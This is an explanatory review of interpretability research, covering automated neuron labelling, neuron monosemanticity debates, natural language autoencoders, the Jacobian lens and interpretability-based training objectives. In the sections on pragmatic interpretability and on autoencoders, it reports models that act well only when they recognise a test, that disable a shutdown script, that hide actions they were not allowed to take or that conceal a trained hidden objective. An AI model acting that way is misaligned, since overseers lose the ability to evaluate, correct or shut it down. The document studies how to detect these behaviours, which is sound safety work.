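These results describe the worst case. A hardness proof typically constructs a network whose weights encode a known hard problem. Training might never produce such weights, and Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may be easier. Similarly, programs routinely solve huge logic problems from chip design, although the general problem is NP-hard. The benchmark's low CMD scores are also somewhat encouraging, but nobody knows the smallest faithful circuits in those models, so we can't tell from the scores how close the methods come to finding them.

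Researchers could test whether the limit matters in practice by training networks of increasing size on the same kind of task and computing their smallest circuits exactly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* is a step toward this, since its searches come with proofs about the circuits they return. If the time for exact search grew exponentially and the fast methods returned circuits increasingly far from the smallest, that would be good evidence that the limit applies to trained networks. Someone might still invent a better algorithm, so a proof would have to show that training on realistic tasks produces networks for which every efficient algorithm usually fails.

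## Using AI to explain neurons, features and circuits in bulk

Even when a circuit passes every test, someone still has to explain its parts, and a large model has too many parts for people to do this by hand. Spending ten minutes on each of the 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take one person 5 million hours, or about 2,500 working years. Since 2023, researchers have had language models write the explanations instead. Some have recently gone back to explaining a model's own neurons, which they now consider easier to understand than the field had assumed. They use AI agents to run the experiments.

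### The labelling loop

OpenAI tried this at scale in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure for each neuron is:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation, such as "names of US states".
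3. Give a second language model only the explanation and some new passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$, where bars mark averages over the tokens:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\;\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

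A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activations, and 0 means they are no help. Only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons had explanations that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to about half the variance in the activations. The test included passages known to activate the neuron strongly, which made high scores easier to get. With random passages alone, the share was 0.2%.

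Anthropic used the same loop on SAE features later that year. Interesting Engineering's *What makes AI brains tick?* describes how Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. The features scored better than the neurons, both in the loop and with a human rater. Much of the field then moved from neurons to learned features.

### What the score misses

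An explanation's score depends on the test passages. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "Ohio", the explanation is "US states", and 5 of 100 test tokens are "Ohio". If only one of the other 95 tokens names a state, the correlation is 0.91. If 15 of them do, it falls to 0.46. Most random passages name few states, so an explanation that is much too broad can still score well.

Explanations can also be too narrow, because the model that writes them is shown only the strongest activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God", but which might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project, describes a milder case, in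 which a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. The labelling tool missed this because it used only the text before each token.

A more basic problem is that the score measures when a neuron fires, not what it does to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this on a prompt about password crackers, where the answer is the program John the Ripper, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated label based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention "John". Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects, even though it has the same effect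 on the output for both.

Features from networks with random weights can also get good scores, so a high average score doesn't prove that the labels describe something the model learned. A more informative test is to replace a neuron's activations with the ones predicted from its label and check whether the model still works.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. One of his main examples is a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that he co-wrote presented it as a clear example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but he now thinks the faces and car fronts have a V shape in common.

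The neuron's response to other images supports this. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a pool table's corner and the front of a bullet train also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's. These cases matter because a link between the objects that activate a neuron is good evidence only if it predicts how the neuron responds to things that nobody used to find the link. Almost any list of objects has something in common that a clever enough person can find after the fact. For example, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces.

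Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. Whether such a neuron has one meaning or two depends partly on how "meaning" is defined.

### Recursive generalization or superposition

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from its first pattern to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, but someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think they were unrelated.

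If the superposition hypothesis is right, a small network should put unrelated concepts in the same neuron, since they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Cammarata instead expects neurons just to become less specific as networks shrink, and he saw them do so when he trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, whereas a larger one has several for particular kinds.

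The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest to interpret, and almost none of its neurons made sense to the researchers who first studied it. Cammarata also found that ordinary improvements in architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. In the circuit that first illustrated superposition, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

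This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more facts than an image classifier, and it doesn't rule out overlap elsewhere in a model. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, for example, has about 1.6 million MLP neurons that all write to a residual stream with only 5,120 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so even if every neuron has a single clear function, later layers have to read signals that overlap.

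### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It counts neuron poles rather than neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product of two terms,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream after normalisation, and $g$ and $u$ are weight vectors. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so $g$ acts as a gate that switches the neuron on. Once the gate is open, $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on $u\cdot h$. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector, so a negative activation pushes the model the opposite way from a positive one. Each sign is a pole, and the two can respond to different text.

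Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, which makes 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 poles. By this estimate, about 229,000 poles have two related jobs and between 66,000 and 131,000 are not yet understood. Even if the estimate is right, a dangerous behaviour could depend on poles that nobody understands, and there is no particular reason to expect those poles to be unimportant.

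The essay also reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper. That paper came out in November, but its main results are for the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023, which news reports often set side by side, aren't directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. A third figure, reported by Hindustan Times, helps show why: Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

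| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | neuron | neuron | neuron pole |
| Test | explanation predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | one main meaning | one main job, small related offshoots allowed |
| Share that passes | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The 1.7% and 70% figures are both for GPT-2 XL, so the rise can't come from a change in the model. It is also too large to be chance, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about 4 points. Some of the rise probably comes from better explanations and some from the easier test. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test because GPT-4 described it badly or because the explanation didn't predict how strongly it fires. Running the 2026 explanations through the 2023 scoring could separate the two causes.

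Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the Qwen figure. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may be unrelated. GPT-2's neurons rarely go far below zero, so the distinction matters little for them.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata accepts that the exact percentage depends on the threshold, for example how weak an activation must be before it no longer counts. In the small sets he has examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the more important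 question is why things share a neuron.

A neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs can turn out to have a single explanation. One researcher studied a neuron in a frontier model that fired on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. But a researcher who attributes every apparent mixture to not having looked hard enough will never conclude that a mixture is real.

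### Testing the descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of these judgements with measurements. It first tests whether weak activations matter. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. The paper then traces which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and groups these small circuits into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

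AI agents ran experiments to write a description of each neuron. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of what could be restored.
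- A model wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is usually easy to rule out. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 16% of the passages it picks out would strongly activate the neuron. The simulation is a better test because it checks whether the description captures the neuron activity that the model depends on, although it covers only strong activations.

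The result on weak activations came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to see whether it holds more widely. The original experiment left the "shared expert", a block that processes every token, unchanged. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

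Larger dense models needed more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the number rose from 31,000 to 187,000. So individual neurons may well become easier to label as models grow, but accounting for a single token takes many more labels.

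In mixture-of-experts models, the router may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons fire on a narrow range of text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested.

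Other work also supports using neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used gradients to trace circuits through them. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This suggests that an analyst who knows the context can usually tell what a neuron is doing there. It doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, because their test allows a neuron to have different effects on different occasions.

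### Agents that explain whole circuits

In a fixed labelling loop, a model sees some examples and guesses an explanation. An agent can also test its guess by writing a sentence that should activate a neuron, ablating the neuron, or looking at what feeds into it. To explain a circuit, the agent has to do this for several parts and work out how they fit together. Some agents, like those trained in *MechRL*, search for the circuit, while others explain components that researchers have already found.

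Haklay and colleagues built an agent that explains circuits by designing experiments on their components and revising its hypotheses as the results come in. Across six circuit analyses from the literature, its explanations appeared competitive with those of human experts. They were wary of this result because the expert explanations may be incomplete or wrong, as with the mislabelled "previous-token head". The agent's underlying model may also have read the published papers during training or made an informed guess, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence of how it would do on a circuit that nobody has explained. They propose checking instead whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another in the model.

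Small error rates also add up over a circuit. If each label has a 95% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the chance that all the labels in a 55-node attribution graph are correct is only 6%. With a 99% chance per label, it rises to 58%. Not every mistake would spoil the explanation, but a reader wouldn't know which labels to doubt. An agent that tests the whole circuit, by predicting the effect of an intervention and then carrying it out, has some chance of catching the errors that matter.

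### When behaviour comes from combinations

Nanda doubts that we would have a complete picture of a model even if agents eventually labelled every neuron correctly. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

As another example, suppose that three neurons each add 2 to the score of the word "Yes", and the model answers "Yes" only if the score passes 5. All three must fire, because any two add only 4. The labels for the three neurons can be accurate without showing this. A researcher who also knew the size of each neuron's effect could work it out by addition, but would first have to know which three neurons to consider. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons and $7\times10^{17}$ triples. The labels also leave out attention, which determines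 what information reaches each neuron.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, while Cammarata says that most neurons are legible. They may both be right, because Cammarata's percentage counts parts with a recognisable job, while Hilton's is an informal estimate of how much of the whole computation people understand. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, also quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

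His argument for optimism is that mapping a whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, much as filled-in answers help with a crossword. He expects deception to consist of smaller parts that researchers would only discover by looking, so after labelling something "deception" they would still need to find those parts.

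The best evidence so far on combinations concerns facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A person can therefore make sense of the combination, at least when they already know which fact to look for. Finding a combination behind a behaviour that nobody suspects is harder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, where comparison with the original model narrows the search. They also used neurons, some chosen by a Claude agent, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which need no explanation of the model's parts.

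## Reading large models without decomposing them fully

The methods described so far are meant to eventually account for every part of a model. Two of the teams that did most to develop them, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, no longer have a complete account as their main goal. They now concentrate on partial readings that help with a particular safety problem, such as finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Two of Anthropic's newer tools turn a frontier model's activations directly into words, but neither shows how the model computed those activations.

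### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. They thought that goal was still far out of reach, while very incomplete understanding had already proved useful. They also thought that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress. The team now ties its projects to "proxy tasks", tasks on today's models with a measurable result that should track progress towards a real safety goal.

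Their main example is their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. But they couldn't say what a lower error was worth, because nobody knew how low it had to be. They learned more from practical tests, including one that compared two kinds of probe. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation $h$, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a small set $S$ of features:

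$$p_{\mathrm{ordinary}} = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad p_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in S} w_i f_i(h) + b\Big)$$

The SAE probe generally did not perform better on unfamiliar kinds of text. The team had predicted it would, reasoning that a classifier built from a few interpretable features should be more robust. SAEs also gave poor results on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

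SAE features could still be the right units despite the probe result, because even a perfect dictionary might offer no advantage if an ordinary probe can already find a good direction from labelled examples. SAEs did help when researchers didn't know what to look for. They revealed features that indicate whether a model knows facts about someone, and they helped to extract a hidden goal. The team concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, but that a researcher with a specific question does better to build a dataset for it.

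Nanda and colleagues give Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model of the new approach. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction $v$ in the activations that represents being tested, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran:

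$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha v$$

This is called steering, and with it misaligned behaviour reappeared about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this much simpler method, although researchers had hoped SAEs would provide cleaner directions.

Researchers sometimes don't need to examine a model's internals to understand its behaviour. In a test where Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems, it sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied.

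### Anthropic's priorities

That investigation worked because Gemini wrote its reasoning down. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that Anthropic changed direction partly because this kind of evidence is declining. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers need ways to inspect activations.

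Anthropic also has more incidents to explain, in which its models and others have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context prompted the action. Lindsey says the team's long-term agenda had been to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work within 18 months, and to describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

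The two teams' reasons only partly overlap. DeepMind's team was dissatisfied with the results of its earlier research, whereas Lindsey's update stresses problems that have become urgent. Neither reason implies that full understanding is impossible.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for several Claude models, including Opus 4.6. An NLA works like an SAE with a passage of text in place of the feature values, and uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study:

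- The activation verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks it to describe an activation, and contains the activation $h$ itself where one token's embedding would normally go. It writes an explanation $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor is a copy cut off at layer $\ell$, the layer that $h$ came from. It reads only the explanation, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its final activation into an estimate of $h$.

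Training lowers the average squared error of that estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\;\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by regression, and the verbalizer (AV) learns by reinforcement learning with the reward $-\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those that give better reconstructions more likely.

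This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both networks on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the NLA explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises the figure to 60–80%. A penalty on the verbalizer also helps keep the text readable. When the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a private code so far.

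However, the explanations contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. It gets broad themes right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Readers can check claims about the input against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not classify even an implausible explanation as false, since it might describe something the model computes.

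Despite this, the explanations can help an investigator find the cause of a problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, as though the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and then found such examples.

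### Test awareness and the auditing game

Anthropic also uses NLAs to detect evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in a model's responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 response and flagged the response if the NLA explanation for any of them referred to being evaluated. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no response expressed suspicion of a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

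False alarms alone could produce a rate close to the 5% line. Each response has 50 explanations, so a false-alarm rate of one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5% of responses. Two flags in 50 sessions are also compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The method misses cases too. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly voiced suspicion, because it samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long.

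Changing how test-like the situation seemed gave better evidence. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the share of flagged responses, and steering it away lowered the share. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise. The measure therefore seems to rise and fall with the model's suspicion, but a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time.

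The auditing game tests whether NLAs help an investigator find a hidden objective. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate in them. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model by questioning it and using various tools. To win, the agent had to report that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Reporting only an individual bias, such as the preference for chocolate, was not enough.

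Agents with an NLA could win without seeing any of the target's training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably observed with earlier tools. NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data. SAEs didn't help in either case because they had features for individual biases but none for the idea that connects them. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they quickly found the fictional study by keyword, and NLAs didn't help. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of separate biases the agents found.

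Two setup details probably helped the NLA. Its networks started as copies of the target, so their weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The result is still meaningful, because an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy, and the SAEs were graded by the same rubric.

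An NLA can suggest what a model is representing, and a second method can test this. A circuit would also show how the model arrived at that representation. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph supported this and showed more of the mechanism. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

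*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Intervention experiments partly answer these objections. In one, researchers took an explanation of Opus 4.6's activations as it wrote a couplet, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and made matching edits throughout. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the explanation captured something the model uses, though probably not the whole plan.

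### The Jacobian lens

NLAs also take a lot of compute. A verbalizer as large as the model has to write hundreds of tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 1,000-token response could take nearly half a million tokens. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives less detail but needs only a matrix multiplication. Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it on 6 July 2026 (*Anthropic's New Paper*, 2026).

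It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which takes the residual stream from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally converts the final layer into logits. This treats the middle layer as though it used the same directions as the last one. The J-lens first translates between them. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, here showing how much each number in the final residual stream $h_L$ changes per small change in each number at layer $\ell$. The lens averages these tables over many token positions, giving each the same weight. With $W_U$ for the output matrix and normalisation left out:

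$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\,\bar J_\ell\,h_\ell$$

The readout consists of the highest-scoring words, which are those the activation would tend to make the model say, averaged over many contexts. They may be neither in the prompt nor likely to come next. For the earlier prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a successful readout would include "Texas", which the model uses but never writes.

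Averaging makes the lens fast, but it loses information. If a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero and the lens shows nothing. Noise is another problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their October refinement, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian $\bar J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$, and combines them with learned weights:

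$$\bar J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c \beta_{\ell,c}\,\bar J_{\ell,c}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses a modified backward pass from a variant called the R-lens, and filters out words that appear spuriously. It is still one matrix per layer, so it is as fast as the original. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

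The original lens may not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the original lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny and old, so the result is weak evidence about how the lens performs on Claude, but it is a reason to compare the two lenses on any new model.

The lens's computational overhead depends on how many words it scores. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring with a small dictionary adds almost no overhead to generating text, although its measurements come from GPT-2 medium. For a model the size of Qwen3-32B, scoring 1,000 chosen words at all 64 layers would take about 330 million multiplications per token, or 1% of the model's own computation. Scoring its whole vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would take more computation than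 running the model.

The J-lens can show that an activation favours a certain word, and an intervention can then test whether the model relies on it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that these methods find the variables in a computation but reveal little about how the model computes them. The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt separated the two-step route from the shortcut, which the lens's list of words can't do. The lens also has no equivalent of an error node, so a thought it can't express as a word doesn't appear.

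### Partial or full understanding

Whether a partial reading is enough depends on the question. It can be enough to catch a model suspecting a test, but showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because the goal may lie in whatever the reading missed. In the auditing game, an NLA trained at a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the link to reward models. NLAs trained at layers two-thirds of the way through didn't, although they often mentioned individual biases. An auditor with only the later-layer NLAs could have missed the objective behind those biases.

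This is probably the best reason to keep aiming at full understanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earlier wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand AI systems' inner workings before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a similar aim of tracing a model's problems to their causes and repairing them with precise edits. Goodfire is a startup with a commercial interest in this, and it employs Nick Cammarata, whose essay argued that most neurons are already readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in that work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

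Another argument is that nobody can predict which basic research will prove useful. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to forecast the uses of a theory before inventing it, and worries that much of the safety field no longer tries to solve alignment. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small steps. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives cases where studying networks closely led to better ones. For example, the discovery of induction heads inspired improved alternatives to the transformer. These cases support basic research, but none of them required a complete account of a model.

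Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep doing it, though they disagree about how large a part. But they think it already attracts too many people, because researchers enjoy it, and they suggest checking after about two weeks whether a new line of exploration is making progress.

Other critics doubt that the ambitious goal is achievable. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that it may not work in steps a person could understand. But no single person has to grasp the whole explanation. Engineers maintain software that none of them understands completely, and AI agents could search an explanation too long for anyone to read. The objection is also weaker for models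 trained to have fewer and simpler parts.

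## Turning interpretability into a term in the training loss

To give a model fewer and simpler parts, training needs a number to lower and, at every step, that number's gradient, which measures how it would change if each weight moved slightly. Human understanding provides neither, because a person may need hours to study one circuit and their verdict has no gradient. Developers therefore use a proxy for understanding, a measurable quantity such as sparsity. An interpretability objective is a proxy that training minimises or keeps within a limit. It only works if improving the proxy also makes the model clearer, and a large network can often improve the proxy without becoming clearer.

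### Penalties and constraints

Let $L(\theta)$ be the task loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $R(\theta)$ be the proxy, with lower values meaning a supposedly clearer model. The penalised form adds the two together:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

The developer fixes the weight $\lambda$ before training, which sets how much task loss the model may give up for each unit of the proxy. The constrained form instead sets the highest acceptable task loss, $\tau$:

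$$\min_\theta\; R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le \tau$$

The two forms can lead to different models. Suppose the proxy is the number of active connections per token, and training could end in any of three models.

| Model | Task loss | Connections | Total, λ = 0.0005 | Total, λ = 0.0011 | Total, λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 100 | 3.050 | 3.110 | 3.200 |
| B | 3.05 | 60 | 3.080 | 3.116 | 3.170 |
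| C | 3.10 | 10 | 3.105 | 3.111 | 3.120 |

With a loss limit of 3.06, the constrained form selects B, but no value of $\lambda$ does. B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.00125, and it beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.001, so raising $\lambda$ changes the result from A directly to C.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a smooth example of the same problem. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x=\pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. Minimising $\cos x + c\sin x$ never gives this answer, whatever the value of $c$. For $c$ below 1 it gives $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and for $c$ above 1 it gives $x=0$, where $\cos x$ is largest. It is hard to know in advance whether a neural network has this problem, because checking would require solving the constrained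 problem first.

Even when a suitable $\lambda$ exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe an experiment in which the goal was to remove half of a network's weights. A systematic search for the right penalty took seven complete runs, whereas a constrained method needed one. In a separate timing test, a constrained run took only 1.6% longer than a penalised one.

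The usual constrained method lets $\lambda$ change during training:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; R(\theta) + \lambda\big(L(\theta)-\tau\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(L(\theta)-\tau)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. $\lambda$ grows while the task loss is above $\tau$, which gives prediction more weight relative to the proxy, and shrinks once the loss falls below $\tau$, which gives the proxy more relative weight.

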